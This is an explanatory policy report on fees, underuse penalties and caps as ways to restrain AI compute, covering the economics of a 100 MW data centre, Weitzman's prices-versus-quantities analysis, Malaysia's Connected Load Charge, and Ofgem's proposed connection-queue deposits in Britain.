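# Fees, underuse penalties and usage limits as ways to restrain AI compute and deployment

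## What a graduated charge on AI compute is and how it changes behaviour

A graduated charge on AI compute is a payment that rises with the amount of computing a firm builds, reserves or uses for AI. It can be a tax on electricity, a penalty on grid capacity that a data centre has reserved but left idle, or a levy on revenue from computing. The broader term "graduated measure" also covers fines that grow with each breach and limits on what a firm may do with its chips. The severity of a graduated measure rises with the quantity, capability or breach at issue, but stops short of an order to shut down.

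Most of the measures now in force are meant to protect power grids or raise money. Those meant to slow the most advanced AI are untested proposals. A charge that works for one purpose may do nothing for another, since a levy can pay for a new substation without slowing AI research.

### Compute and its units

Compute is the chips and running time that developers use to train and operate AI models. To train a model, a developer runs very large amounts of text or other data through it and adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs improve. Inference is the calculation that produces an answer each time somebody sends the finished model a question. Both run mainly on graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar chips, which carry out thousands of simple calculations at once. Operators mount the chips in servers and the servers in cabinets called racks. *From Chips to Grids*, a study by the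 European think tank interface, puts the power draw of a traditional data-centre rack at roughly 5 to 15 kilowatts and that of an AI rack at 30 to 120.

Researchers usually state the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations performed on chips. Sellers of inference instead count tokens, which *How should AI be priced?* (Toulouse School of Economics) describes as fragments of text. A token is about a short word or part of one, and providers quote prices per million tokens. In 2025, buyers on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many models, paid on average close to $1 per million tokens they sent and about $2 to $4 per million they received, according to *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025).

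Builders and grid companies measure the rate at which a site can draw electricity in megawatts (MW). A site that draws one megawatt for an hour uses one megawatt-hour. A gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts, enough to power around a million US homes according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Megawatts, tokens and FLOP do not convert into one another at a fixed rate. Newer chips perform more operations per megawatt, and a small model needs fewer operations per token than a large one, so a charge based on one unit only loosely reflects use of the others.

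### A 100 MW data centre as yardstick

A levy per megawatt and a levy on revenue are hard to compare unless both are applied to the same accounts. The example here is a US data centre whose computing equipment can draw 100 MW, which is small compared with the newest sites. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* projects that AI data centres in the United States will together need 20 to 30 GW by late 2027.

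The grid connection has to be larger than 100 MW because cooling and electrical losses use additional power. Epoch AI estimates that a whole facility uses about 1.3 times as much power as its computing equipment. It also estimates that construction costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else, such as land, buildings and electrical equipment.

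A separate Epoch AI model puts yearly costs at $8.5 million per megawatt of computing equipment. This includes the purchase price of hardware and buildings spread over their working lives, the return investors require, and running costs. Its electricity inputs are a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, equipment that runs on average at 71% of its rated power, and 14% extra electricity for cooling and other overheads. The table scales these figures to 100 MW.

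| Item | 100 MW yardstick |
|---|---|
| Grid capacity the site reserves | about 130 MW |
| Construction cost with computing hardware | about $4.4 billion |
| Construction cost without it | about $1.4 billion |
| Electricity bill | about $59 million a year |
| Total cost of owning and running the site | about $850 million a year |
| Revenue at which the site breaks even | about $850 million a year |

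The revenue line is the least certain. It shows only what an owner must take in to cover costs and satisfy investors. A company that sells a popular model may earn much more from the same chips, while a developer that uses them for experiments earns nothing from them that year. The total cost also depends on how long the computing hardware lasts. It is about $1.3 billion a year if the hardware lasts three years and about $700 million if it lasts seven. Epoch AI built the model for a 1 GW site, and an earlier version for a 100 MW site with older chips came to $10.8 million per megawatt, so a site of the yardstick's size may cost somewhat more than the table shows.

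Electricity is a small part of the yearly cost, at around 7% of the central figure of $850 million. Its share is about 4.5% if the hardware lasts three years and about 8.4% if it lasts seven. On the central figure, a charge that doubled the power bill would raise the cost of computing by about 7%. The brokerage Bernstein also finds, in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, that power is the largest operating cost but that operating costs are modest compared with the capital outlay.

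### Two meanings of utilisation

Several measures penalise unused capacity, which can refer to electricity or to chips. Electricity utilisation is the power a site draws divided by the power it has reserved. Based on Epoch AI's inputs, the yardstick site draws about 81 MW on average and has reserved 130 MW, so its electricity utilisation is 62%. Chip utilisation is the share of installed computing capacity that does useful work.

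Two hypothetical sites have each reserved 130 MW. The first has filled every hall and draws 117 MW, or 90% of its reserved power, but its software is poor and its chips complete only 40% of the operations they could perform. The second has installed fewer than half of its planned racks and draws 52 MW, or 40%, but keeps those chips 85% busy with paying customers. Malaysia has a shortfall charge, which a site owes when it uses less than a set share of its reserved power. Such a charge would fall on the second site but not the first.

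The gap between the two measures matters in practice to the companies themselves. In a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), OpenAI explained that needless memory movement, synchronisation and badly arranged data can leave GPUs idle even when each operation is fast. A utility reads electricity utilisation off a meter at the site boundary, but an inspector measuring chip utilisation needs the operator's own logs and some agreement on which work counts as useful.

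### The parts of a graduated measure

Suppose a government charges $20,000 a year for each megawatt of reserved capacity between 50 and 100, and $40,000 for each megawatt above 100. At these illustrative rates, the yardstick site would owe 50 × $20,000 plus 30 × $40,000, or $2.2 million a year, which is about 0.25% of its yearly cost.

In this example, the charge base (the quantity on which the government calculates the bill) is reserved megawatts. The thresholds are 50 and 100 MW, and the two rates make up the rate schedule. A higher rate applies only to the megawatts above a threshold. If it applied to all of a site's megawatts once the site crossed a threshold, a 100 MW site would owe $2 million and a 101 MW site just over $4 million. Owners would stop at 100 MW or split one campus into two companies.

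*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) shows how much companies' responses depend on what is taxed. A tax on electricity use encourages them to use less electricity, while a tax on reserved capacity encourages them to forecast their demand better and keep it steady. Neither tax rises when a firm gets more computation from the same power. A hardware tax would apply to chip purchases, and a revenue tax would not apply to a developer that trains models all year but sells nothing.

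Someone must then measure the base. Utilities already record electricity use, as Faivre and Cen point out, but their meters cannot separate AI from other computing. Faivre and Cen ask whether a search engine's electricity use counts as AI-related when its search data is later used to train models. Providers count tokens because they bill by them, but this may change. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, would like to move business customers from paying by the token to paying for completed work, Fortune (2026) reported. FLOP are the hardest to verify from outside because developers hold the records of their own training runs.

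The payer is the party that legally owes the charge. The party that sends in the money, which Faivre and Cen call the remitter, can be a different party. For example, a data-centre operator might collect a tax from the AI companies that rent its servers and pass it on. Exemptions for small firms or for research reduce the number of payers, but companies can dispute whether they qualify.

The last part of a charge is the consequence of not paying. A tax authority can add interest and sue. A utility can keep a deposit and eventually disconnect the customer, so a graduated measure can still end in a shutdown. A fine for breaking a rule differs from a charge because paying it does not buy permission to continue, although a firm that finds the fine cheap may treat it as a charge.

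### How much a charge reduces use

Economists describe the response of buyers with the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in the quantity they buy divided by the percentage change in price. Write ε for the elasticity and t for the price rise as a share of the old price. Then, for small changes,

change in use ≈ ε × t.

With an elasticity of −0.5, a 10% price rise cuts use by about 5%. Multiplying the elasticity by the price change overstates the effect of large price rises, so a common alternative multiplies the old quantity by (1 + t)^ε, where t is the proportional price rise and ε is the elasticity. If the price doubles at the same elasticity, this formula gives a 29% cut in use, compared with 50% from the simpler method.

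In this formula, t is the rise in the price that users pay for computing. A tax rate on one input is usually far larger than the price rise it causes. Suppose a tax doubles the yardstick site's electricity bill, the owner passes on every dollar, and the elasticity is −0.5. The price of computing then rises 7% and use falls about 3.5%. Cutting use by a fifth under the same assumptions would require a charge that adds 56% to the price. At the site's original volume, that is nearly $480 million a year, which is about eight times its entire electricity bill and much more than an ordinary grid fee.

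Nobody has established the true elasticity. The most careful recent estimate comes from Demirer and colleagues, who used 32,539 daily observations from OpenRouter. Several companies often serve the same openly available model at different prices, so they could compare quantities while holding the model's quality fixed. The elasticity was −1.11 with that control and −0.55 without it, because better models both cost more and sell more. This figure measures demand for one provider's copy of a model, and customers can get the same model from another provider. OpenRouter's routing software also favours cheap providers, so part of the measured sensitivity comes from the software rather than from customers' choices. Demirer and colleagues conclude that demand across the whole market responds substantially less to price, at least in the short run, and they leave open how firms respond over years.

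Discounts in summer 2026 provide a rougher check. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that when OpenAI cut the effective prices of two models on the marketplace, by up to 60% for Terra and 90% for Luna, their daily tokens rose 5.6-fold and 13.8-fold respectively. A sister model at full price gained about 11%. Taken at face value, the increases for Terra and Luna imply price elasticities of about −1.9 and −1.1. But most of the recorded growth was switching, as roughly three quarters of the market share the two models gained came from other developers' models. Some of the growth was also probably ordinary adoption, because both models were less than three weeks old when the discounts began.

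If a tax covers every provider, customers can't avoid it by switching, so the smaller, market-wide number applies. The larger number becomes relevant again if some providers escape the tax.

AI prices are also falling. OpenAI, for example, cut Luna's list price by 80% on a single day in July 2026. When prices fall that much, a 10% charge slows the growth of use, but total use can keep rising while the charge is in place. These figures also all describe customers who buy inference, so they don't show how much a developer would cut its own training and experiments if those became more expensive. A company that fears losing its lead may just pay the charge, which is one argument for capping research compute directly.

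### Who bears the charge, and what escapes it

The incidence of a charge is how its burden is split between buyers and sellers, regardless of who hands over the money. The standard result is that the side of the market that responds less to price bears more of the charge. If ε_s is the elasticity of supply and ε is the elasticity of demand, buyers bear a share of about ε_s / (ε_s + |ε|). With a supply elasticity of 2 and a demand elasticity of −0.5, buyers pay 80% of the charge through higher prices.

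Supply is much more flexible in the long run than in the short run. Once a company has spent $4.4 billion on the yardstick site, it will keep the site running as long as revenue covers the running costs, so a new charge comes mostly out of its profit. But if charges deter companies from building new sites, capacity grows more slowly, prices settle higher than they would have, and the burden shifts to customers. Critics of AI taxes object that consumers end up paying. Faivre and Cen reply that a corrective tax, which aims to reduce a harmful activity, often works by raising consumer prices. This reply does not apply to a government that only wanted technology companies to pay for their own grid connections.

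Leakage occurs when an activity moves to a place, firm or technology that the charge does not cover. A developer can train abroad, rent compute from an exempt operator, or avoid a fee on grid power by installing gas turbines on site. There is some sign that location responds to cost. According to interface, OpenAI paused a data-centre project in the United Kingdom in April 2026, citing high electricity prices and regulatory uncertainty. Because OpenAI cited both reasons, it is unclear how much price contributed to the decision.

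How much leakage matters depends on what the charge is for. If a data centre moves from a crowded grid to one with spare capacity, the charge has relieved the crowded grid but will raise less revenue. If a training run moves to another country, the charge has done nothing to slow frontier AI.

### Charges against caps

A government can also cap the amount of compute firms use instead of charging for it. A regulator with full knowledge could get the same result either way, since for every cap there is a charge that leads firms to use the same amount. The economist Martin Weitzman asked in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) which method is better when the regulator does not know what restraint will cost.

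Let q be the amount of restraint, for example the amount of computation developers forgo. Restraint has a cost C(q), in lost products and research, and a benefit B(q), in harm avoided. Each further unit of restraint costs more and brings less benefit than the last, so the slope of marginal cost, C″, is positive and the slope of marginal benefit, B″, is negative. The regulator's estimate of marginal cost is wrong by a random amount α, with mean zero and variance σ².

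Under a cap, restraint stays at the planned level q̂ however wrong the estimate was. Under a charge, firms hold back until their true marginal cost equals the charge, and restraint comes out at q̂ − α/C″. When restraint proves expensive, firms do less of it and pay. This flexibility is worth σ²/(2C″) on average. It also makes the amount of restraint unpredictable, at an average loss of σ²|B″|/(2C″²). The difference is the advantage of a charge over a cap:

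Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / (2C″²).

A charge is better when marginal cost is steeper than marginal benefit, and a cap is better in the opposite case. With σ² = 4, C″ = 2 and a benefit slope of −1, Δ is +0.5, so the charge is better. With a benefit slope of −6, Δ is −2, so the cap is better, and by four times as much. Weitzman's example of a steep benefit is the level of pollution at which a river just becomes unfit for swimming. Near such a point, a small error in the charge does great damage, so a regulator does better to set the quantity.

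This formula explains much of the disagreement over how to restrain AI. If harm grows smoothly with the amount of computing, the benefit curve is flat and a charge suits it. Weitzman (2018), in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, notes that economists favour carbon taxes for this reason, since a few years' emissions add little to the stock already in the air. If a training run past a certain size could produce a system that nobody can control, the benefit of stopping just short of that size is enormous, and a cap is the better tool. But nobody knows what that size is. When the danger point could lie anywhere in a wide range, the expected benefit curve is flatter, which weakens the case for a cap without removing it.

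Two smaller results in Weitzman's 1974 paper tend to favour caps for frontier AI. Charges do better when many independent producers face different costs, because under a single price the producers who can cut back most cheaply do most of the cutting. Frontier developers are few and use similar technology, so this advantage is probably smaller for them. Caps do better when restraint costs most at the times it brings the most benefit. A period of rapid AI progress could well be such a time, because the computation forgone would be at its most valuable and possibly its most dangerous, but this is a guess about AI that can't be settled from Weitzman's theorem.

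Weitzman (2019) extended the analysis to several jurisdictions that act strategically and found that each does best to choose between a charge and a cap based on the slopes of its own costs and benefits. A country that counts only the harm within its borders may therefore choose a charge when a cap would be better for the world as a whole.

Weitzman observes that a fixed price combined with a floor and a ceiling on quantity does better in expectation than a price or a quantity alone, each of which is a special case of the combination. A graduated charge can come close to this if its rate is low over most of the range and rises steeply near some quantity of compute. Firms then face much the same incentives as under an ordinary tax until their use nears that quantity, where the charge acts much like a cap. To decide where the steep rise should begin, the regulator still needs the same knowledge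 of costs and harms as it would to set a cap.

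## Malaysia's charge on data centres that underuse reserved electricity

Malaysia charges customers who use less electricity than they reserved. The state-run utility, Tenaga Nasional Berhad (TNB), calls this the Connected Load Charge. It is meant to protect the grid and the other customers who pay for the grid. Factories can owe the charge too, but data centres have made it a political issue because they reserve far more capacity than they use.

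Malaysia's data centres drew 603 MW in June 2025 against a declared maximum of 1,276 MW, according to a parliamentary answer cited in Malaysiakini's *Memanfaatkan limpahan ekonomi dari pusat data*. By August 2026 they drew 1,374 MW of the 2,346 MW they had contracted, according to figures the energy minister, Fadillah Yusof, gave Parliament, reported in Malaysiakini's *政府拟数据中心能源指南，鼓励自发电减少依赖电网*. Two other readings fall between these. S&P Global Ratings gave one for 2025, cited in The Business Times' *Malaysia data centre boom enters ‘reset mode’ as resource, funding realities bite*, and Fadillah gave one for April 2026 in a written reply, reported in Choy (2026), *Malaysia’s data centres using only half of approved power, water capacity*.

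| Date | Power drawn | Power reserved | Share used | Unused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 603 MW | 1,276 MW | 47% | 673 MW |
| 2025 | 850 MW | 1,550 MW | 55% | 700 MW |
| April 2026 | 1,102 MW | 2,050 MW | 54% | 948 MW |
| August 2026 | 1,374 MW | 2,346 MW | 59% | 972 MW |

The share in use rose over these 14 months, but so did the unused amount, because new contracts kept arriving faster than new load.

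These figures are uncertain. CNA's *Peninsular Malaysia power use seen up 4.9% in 2027* cites a government report that puts use in 2025 at 710 MW, not 850 MW. The percentage of capacity used depends even more on how capacity is measured. Bernama's *TNB Supplies Power To 36 Data Centres Through 1Q 2026* (2026) gives 36 operating sites a planned supply capacity of about 4.5 GW, roughly twice the contracted figure. Those sites drew 1.05 GW in the first quarter of 2026, or 23% of planned capacity, according to The Star's *TNB demand surges on data centre expansion* (2026). The planned figure probably counts what each site will need when it is full, and the contracted figure what it has contracted for so far.

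### What the rule says

According to S&P's July 2026 account, data centre operators declare their electricity demand for each year, and in the first four years they pay RM8.50 ($2.07) per kilowatt per month if utilisation falls below 85%. S&P described the charge as part of a new framework against speculative applications. *Pusat data berdepan penalti jika gagal guna tenaga ditempah*, a Malaysian newspaper article from 1 January 2026, had described it the same way, relying on a note from the brokerage BIMB Securities.

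Some version of the charge existed before 15 January 2021, because *Implementation of Enhanced Terms for Connection Charge & Connected Load Charge* (2021), from the utility TNB, announced revised terms from that date. By February 2025 Fadillah was citing the charge as a model for penalising unused water reservations, according to Malay Mail's *Putrajaya* (2025). TNB's *Connection Charge Book* (2025) gives the full terms and says that the Energy Commission, the industry regulator, approved them for use from January 2021. The book allows for later amendments, so the 85% threshold could be more recent than the charge.

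The book sets the charge at RM8.50 for each kilowatt by which a customer's maximum demand falls below a reference level. Maximum demand is the highest demand TNB's meter records for the month's bill. In years one to four after connection, the reference level is 85% of the demand declared for that year. In years five and six, it is 75% of the final demand, the full load for which TNB built the connection. The charge ends after six years. An existing customer that asks for more power faces a similar schedule lasting five years.

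TNB therefore measures the shortfall from 85% of reserved power, using a site's peak demand rather than its average. The yardstick site from the previous section averages 62% of its reserved power, but it would owe nothing in a month when its peak reached 85%. The national figures above therefore don't show how many sites owe the charge.

The RM8.50 penalty and the Connected Load Charge are the same charge, although some press reports describe them as two. The rate may no longer be RM8.50. *Tiered AFA from 2027 based on 'cost causation' still being studied* (2026) reports that the deputy energy minister, Abdul Rahman Mohamad, told Parliament in November 2026 that the government had revised the charge to cut excessive bookings. The opinion article in Malaysiakini says the government raised it. Neither article gives a new rate or the date of the change, so the calculations below use RM8.50.

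### The allowance for gradual filling

Operators connect a data centre to the grid, then install racks hall by hall as customers sign and chips arrive. This can take years, so an operator with a half-empty building is not necessarily hoarding power. The trade ministry accepts this and says yearly declarations let supply follow each site's needs, according to w.media's *Malaysia tightens rules to prevent ‘phantom’ power demand by data centers* (2026).

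TNB's book illustrates the schedule with a 10 MW customer. Multiplied by ten, the example looks like this:

| Year after connection | Declared demand | Peak that avoids the charge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 MW | 17 MW |
| 2 | 40 MW | 34 MW |
| 3 | 60 MW | 51 MW |
| 4 | 80 MW | 68 MW |
| 5 and 6 | 100 MW | 75 MW |

An operator on this schedule whose site peaks at 50 MW in year three is 1 MW short and owes RM8,500 a month. This allowance is arguably too generous, because the operator writes the schedule. It could declare 5, 10, 15 and 20 MW in its first four years while TNB builds for 100 MW, and owe almost nothing until the fifth year.

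The allowance is also inflexible because a customer declares its peak demand for the first four years only once, at the start. If its actual peak exceeds a declaration, TNB bases later reference levels on the higher number. In the book's example, a customer that declared 4 MW for its second year but reached 9 MW has its reference calculated from 9 MW until the end of year four. Customers therefore have some reason to avoid a brief burst of work that would push their peak above the declared level.

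An operator can also fall short for reasons outside its control. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 gives data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies 90 days to obtain a licence, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). A Malaysian operator that loses such a tenant would fall short of its declared demand even if it had not hoarded electricity capacity.

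### What underuse costs

The three rows below show what an operator owes if it declared 100 MW for the current year and peaks at 50 MW. They cover TNB's terms and a stricter reading that counts every unused megawatt.

| Basis | Shortfall | Monthly charge | Yearly charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% threshold, years 1–4 | 35 MW | RM297,500 | about $870,000 |
| 75% threshold, years 5–6 | 25 MW | RM212,500 | about $620,000 |
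| All unused capacity | 50 MW | RM425,000 | about $1.24 million |

If the yardstick site peaked at half of its 130 MW in its first four years, the charge would be about $1.13 million a year, or 0.13% of the site's $850 million yearly cost when fully equipped. A half-filled site has fewer chips and costs less, but even if its costs were half as high, the charge would be under 0.3% of them. The yardstick uses US prices, but no plausible adjustment for Malaysia would make the charge a large part of the site's costs.

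Ordinary electricity prices matter far more to these companies than the shortfall charge. Malay Mail's *Malaysia’s data centre operators face higher power costs under new tariff structure* (2025) reports a data-centre consultant's estimate that the July 2025 tariff restructuring would cost a 100 MW facility an extra $15 million to $20 million a year before fuel surcharges. That is roughly 17 to 23 times the shortfall charge on a half-used site of the same size. Further increases may follow. Malaysiakini's *Govt mulls multi-tier electricity rate for data centres* reports that Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim wants to revise data-centre tariffs and that the government will study higher tiers for very profitable companies.

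### Does it deter hoarding?

An operator can avoid the charge by reserving less power, which is what TNB wants. According to the book, over-declaration wastes generating capacity, and all consumers bear the cost. But the incentive is weak, because holding 100 MW entirely idle costs at most RM722,500 a month, or $2.1 million a year. S&P estimates that 2 GW of new Malaysian capacity will cost more than $20 billion, excluding AI chips, so a 100 MW site costs at least $1 billion to build. A company that expects grid connections to become scarce could well pay 0.2% of that each year to keep its reserved power.

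The Connected Load Charge also starts only when TNB connects the supply, so a developer that wins approval and never builds doesn't owe it. Malaysiakini reports that by August 2026 data-centre projects had approval for 12.3 GW, more than five times the amount under contract.

Other terms in TNB's book probably do more to discourage speculation. When expected electricity sales over 15 years would cover the cost of a high-voltage connection, the customer pays no connection fee but must lodge a refundable deposit of 25% of the project's cost. TNB keeps the deposit if the customer fails to reach 75% of final demand within six years. If the connection for a 100 MW site cost RM400 million, for example, the deposit would be RM100 million. An operator that declared the full 100 MW from the start and never passed 50 MW would lose that deposit, and would owe about RM19 million in shortfall charges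 over the six years. TNB also applies a minimum monthly charge in the first five years. For new projects, a government task force now asks for evidence such as customer contracts and proof of finance before giving approval, according to w.media.

The rise in utilisation from 47% to 59% does not show that the charge works, because the charge applied throughout those 14 months and there is no earlier period without it to compare with. Maturing sites would have raised the share anyway. Fadillah's answers to Parliament give totals for power drawn and reserved, but not how many operators paid or how much TNB collected.

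### Does it increase computing?

The other way to avoid the charge is to use more electricity. An operator with unused capacity can cut its prices to attract tenants, install chips sooner or run its own jobs on idle machines. Each extra kilowatt of peak demand reduces the bill by RM8.50 until the site reaches the threshold. In this respect, a penalty on underuse is the reverse of a tax on computing, because it makes the next unit of use cheaper. A government that adopted one to slow AI would give operators a reason to run more computing.

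Malaysia's rate gives operators little incentive to run machines pointlessly to escape the penalty. In an example from TNB's book, customers on the high-voltage tariff pay RM21.76 in capacity charges and RM23.06 in network charges for each kilowatt of monthly peak demand. An operator would therefore spend RM44.82, plus the cost of energy, to save RM8.50. Large data centres are on a separate ultra-high-voltage tariff, so their exact figures differ.

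The penalty acts as a small discount on useful work. Over a month of continuous running, RM8.50 per kilowatt comes to 1.2 sen (hundredths of a ringgit) per kilowatt-hour. Data centres pay about 60 sen on average, according to EdgeProp's *Data centres in Malaysia to pay 10%–15% more for electricity, analysts say*, so the discount is about 2% of the power price and about 0.4% of the full cost of computing at the yardstick site. If operators passed the whole discount on to customers, and demand had the previous section's elasticity of −0.5, computing would grow by about 0.2%.

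Raising the penalty to stop hoarding would encourage waste once the penalty passed about RM45 per kilowatt, at the high-voltage rates in TNB's example. An operator with idle chips would then save money by running them on any task long enough to register a peak. A larger deposit mostly avoids this problem because the operator can recover the money by reaching its target once and has no monthly reason to waste power.

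Malaysia's government isn't trying to reduce AI, so none of this is a failure by its own standards. In September 2026, the head of the Energy Commission said that there was no specific limit on data centres' electricity use and that approvals depended on what the system could supply (Bernama, 2026). According to CNA's *Malaysia’s curb on non-AI data centres seen as ‘strategic throttle’*, Anwar has said that the federal government has been turning away non-AI data centres for about two years. That policy keeps scarce grid capacity for AI, and the shortfall charge encourages operators to use the capacity they reserve.

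### The promise to bill all unused capacity

In October 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, described stricter terms than those TNB had published. He told Parliament that an operator that applied for 200 MW and used 100 MW would still have to pay for the rest, and that the government would not let operators run if they refused to pay, according to Malaysiakini's *数据中心自承电网升级成本，未用容量亦需缴费*. On 12 November he said that if a site booked 100 MW and used 50 MW, the other 50 MW "will still be billed", The Vanguard USA (2026) reported.

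Taken literally, Johari's statement removes the 15% margin and produces the RM425,000 a month in the last row of the cost table. But he named no rate, and "billed" could mean something other than the RM8.50 penalty. If operators paid the high-voltage capacity and network charges on unused power, the same 50 MW would cost RM2.24 million a month, more than seven times what TNB's terms require. He may also have been simplifying the existing rule for a general audience. TNB's book, which is more precise, counts underuse from 85%.

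On the same day that he spoke about unused power, Johari announced a law that would require data centres to report information including their electricity use and the number of GPUs they import. He said that some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported GPUs and then re-exported them. The US restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and Malaysia wants to show that chips arriving under those rules stay in the country. The Jakarta Post reported that he later narrowed the plan to GPUs covered by US export controls.

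The Digital Ministry is drafting the wider legislation, the Digital Infrastructure (Data Centre) Bill. It expects to bring the bill to Parliament in 2027 if the government approves it, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*.

### Why a power meter cannot count chips

Officials could compare the chips a site has imported with the electricity it draws. For example, a site that reports 50,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, each rated at 1,000 watts, but draws only 5 MW cannot be running them all. The operator may have an innocent explanation, since months can pass between importing a chip and switching it on.

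Officials cannot use this method to calculate an exact number of chips from electricity use. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* lists the obstacles. Nvidia rates its H100 and H200 chips at 700 watts and its B200 at 1,000, and chips often draw less than their rating. Processors, memory, storage, networking equipment and cooling also use the same supply, in proportions that vary from site to site.

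These uncertainties multiply, so reasonable assumptions can give chip counts that differ by more than a factor of two. If a meter reads 50 MW and half of that power reaches B200s running at their full rated power, the building holds 25,000 of them. If 60% instead reaches H100s running at 70% of their rated power, it holds about 61,000.

Smuggling would usually involve much smaller numbers of chips. A thousand B200s draw perhaps 2 MW, including their servers and cooling. If a tenant shipped them abroad, the meter reading at a 50 MW site would fall by 4%, which an operator could attribute to lower use that month. Tom's Hardware suggests that billing for unused capacity would also discourage such diversion, but the charge is small compared with the cost of the hardware. At RM8.50 per kilowatt, leaving those 2 MW unused costs at most RM17,000 (about $4,100) a month, while Epoch AI estimates that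 computing hardware costs around $30 million per megawatt.

Limiting disclosure to export-controlled GPUs makes the comparison even harder. The meter records the power drawn by every machine in the building, but the register would list only some of them, so an operator could attribute a gap to hardware it does not have to report. Many operators also know little about the machines on their premises. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told The Star that colocation companies, which rent space, power and cooling to firms that bring their own servers, may have limited knowledge of who ultimately uses the computing. Inspectors would need to check serial numbers on site to get an accurate count, and Johari has not said whether the law will provide for that.

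## Deposits and minimum bills for grid capacity in Britain, Ohio and Texas

*Curate* (2026), a consultation by Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, proposes a deposit for developers still queuing for power, a stage that Malaysia's shortfall charge does not cover. In the United States, the utility AEP Ohio makes new data centres pay for most of the capacity they contract for, whether or not they use it. Texas also has connection charges, but its governor still stopped new data-centre approvals in August 2026.

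Like Malaysia's charge, these measures are meant to protect power grids, not to slow AI. The British government wants far more AI data centres than Britain has now.

### Why Britain's queue grew

Britain's connection queue grew from 41 GW of contracted demand in November 2024 to 125 GW in June 2025, while the country's peak demand in 2025 was 45 GW. Ofgem attributes about 73 GW of the queue to about 315 data-centre projects, although the figure in its press summary of the same proposals is at least 80 GW. Projects of 100 MW or more account for 93% of the data-centre capacity. Building all the data-centre projects in the queue would cost about £693 billion, or 23% of annual UK GDP.

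Much of this demand will never materialise. Ofgem calls a project speculative if it has no credible end user, or if its developer doesn't appear able and willing to finish it. Developers keep such projects in the queue because a place costs little and can be very valuable. Land with planning permission and a grid connection sells for much more than land without them, and some firms specialise in acquiring land, securing both and selling the site. Such a firm may hold several places in the queue and need to sell only one. The opportunity has also attracted battery developers, who converted at least 9 GW of planned projects in the transmission queue into data centres between May 2024 and August 2025.

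Network companies plan reinforcements for projects that will never connect to the grid, consumers pay for some of that work, and developers who are ready to build wait behind those who are not.

### What a developer would put up

The proposed fee is the project's requested capacity multiplied by an average construction cost of £9.5 million per MW and by a percentage that Ofgem has yet to choose. The consultation offers a range of 2.5% to 7.5%, which gives £237,500 to £712,500 per MW. A 100 MW project would need to secure between £23.75 million and £71.25 million.

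The average comes from developers' estimates. It probably excludes the cost of most of the AI chips, because it is close to what the 100 MW yardstick site costs without computing hardware. For a site full of AI chips, the deposit would be roughly 1% to 3% of the total investment.

The developer provides the security when it accepts a connection offer and gets it back at energisation, when the site's supply goes live. The security can be cash, a bank's letter of credit or a performance bond, which is a guarantee that a bank or another company will pay. A developer forfeits the whole sum if it abandons its project or switches to something other than a data centre. If it reduces its requested capacity, it forfeits the part that belongs to the megawatts it gives up. Forfeited money would reduce the network charges that consumers pay.

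The fee would also apply to projects already in the queue, where most of the problem lies. Their developers could leave the queue without paying before the fee takes effect. After that, developers with a signed offer would have three months to provide the security, and those with an unsigned offer would have two. Projects due to connect within six months would be exempt.

Ofgem considered charging a higher percentage on larger projects but decided against it, partly because developers might split a campus to stay in a lower band. The payment therefore rises with the number of megawatts at a flat rate. The fee applies only from 40 MW, so a 39 MW project would owe nothing, while a 40 MW project would have to secure at least £9.5 million. Projects above the threshold make up 99% of queued data-centre capacity, so the exemption matters little today, but developers may start to ask for 39 MW.

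Ofgem also considered a deposit that grows over time. It gave this option the top mark for prompting developers to leave the queue when their projects fail, since each increase makes them reconsider. But it preferred the single lump sum, which it judged simpler to run and a stronger deterrent to joining. In an earlier consultation, 36 respondents had supported the growing deposit and 18 the lump sum.

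For batteries, the regulator favours a fee that rises over time. BCLP's *Ofgem Proposes New Commitment Fee To Tackle Battery Storage Queue Oversubscription* (2026) describes a fee that would apply once a technology's contracted capacity exceeds the national target by more than 50%. It would start at £3,000 per MW, increase to £5,000 after six months, and then rise by £5,000 every six months to a maximum of £25,000. It would end when the excess fell below 25%. The measure is graduated because its severity depends on how oversubscribed the queue is. But the fee would take two and a half years to reach its maximum, which is about a tenth of the lowest fee proposed for data centres.

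### When a place in the queue is worth holding

Suppose a developer has a chance p of building its project, which would be worth V to it once connected. It must secure a deposit F, pay a yearly financing rate r on that deposit, and wait T years. The place is worth holding only if

pV > (1 − p)F + rFT.

The left side is the expected gain. On the right, the developer loses the deposit with probability 1 − p and pays to finance it in either case. Solving for p gives the break-even chance of building:

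p* = F(1 + rT) / (V + F).

Without a deposit, p* is zero. Unless study costs or other security deter it, a developer then has reason to keep its place in the queue, however unlikely it is to build. This largely explains a queue almost three times the size of peak demand.

The rest of the values come from Ofgem's model of a hypothetical 100 MW data centre. It uses a financing rate of 10.95%, the average cost of capital that developers reported. At the end of 2026, the project is worth £210 million if it connects in 2029, £163 million if it connects in 2032 and £127 million if it connects in 2035. The formula uses values at the date of connection, so these sums must be grown at 10.95% a year, which gives about £287 million, £304 million and £324 million.

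A project with a 20% chance of being built and a three-year wait has an expected gain of £57 million (0.2 × £287 million). At the lowest proposed fee, the expected forfeit is £19 million and financing costs £8 million, so the developer keeps its place. At the highest, these rise to £57 million and £23 million, and the developer is better off leaving. A firm that holds five such places and expects to build on one faces the same sums multiplied by five.

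| Connection date | Wait | Break-even chance at £237,500 per MW | Break-even chance at £712,500 per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 3 years | 10% | 26% |
| 2032 | 6 years | 12% | 31% |
| 2035 | 9 years | 14% | 36% |

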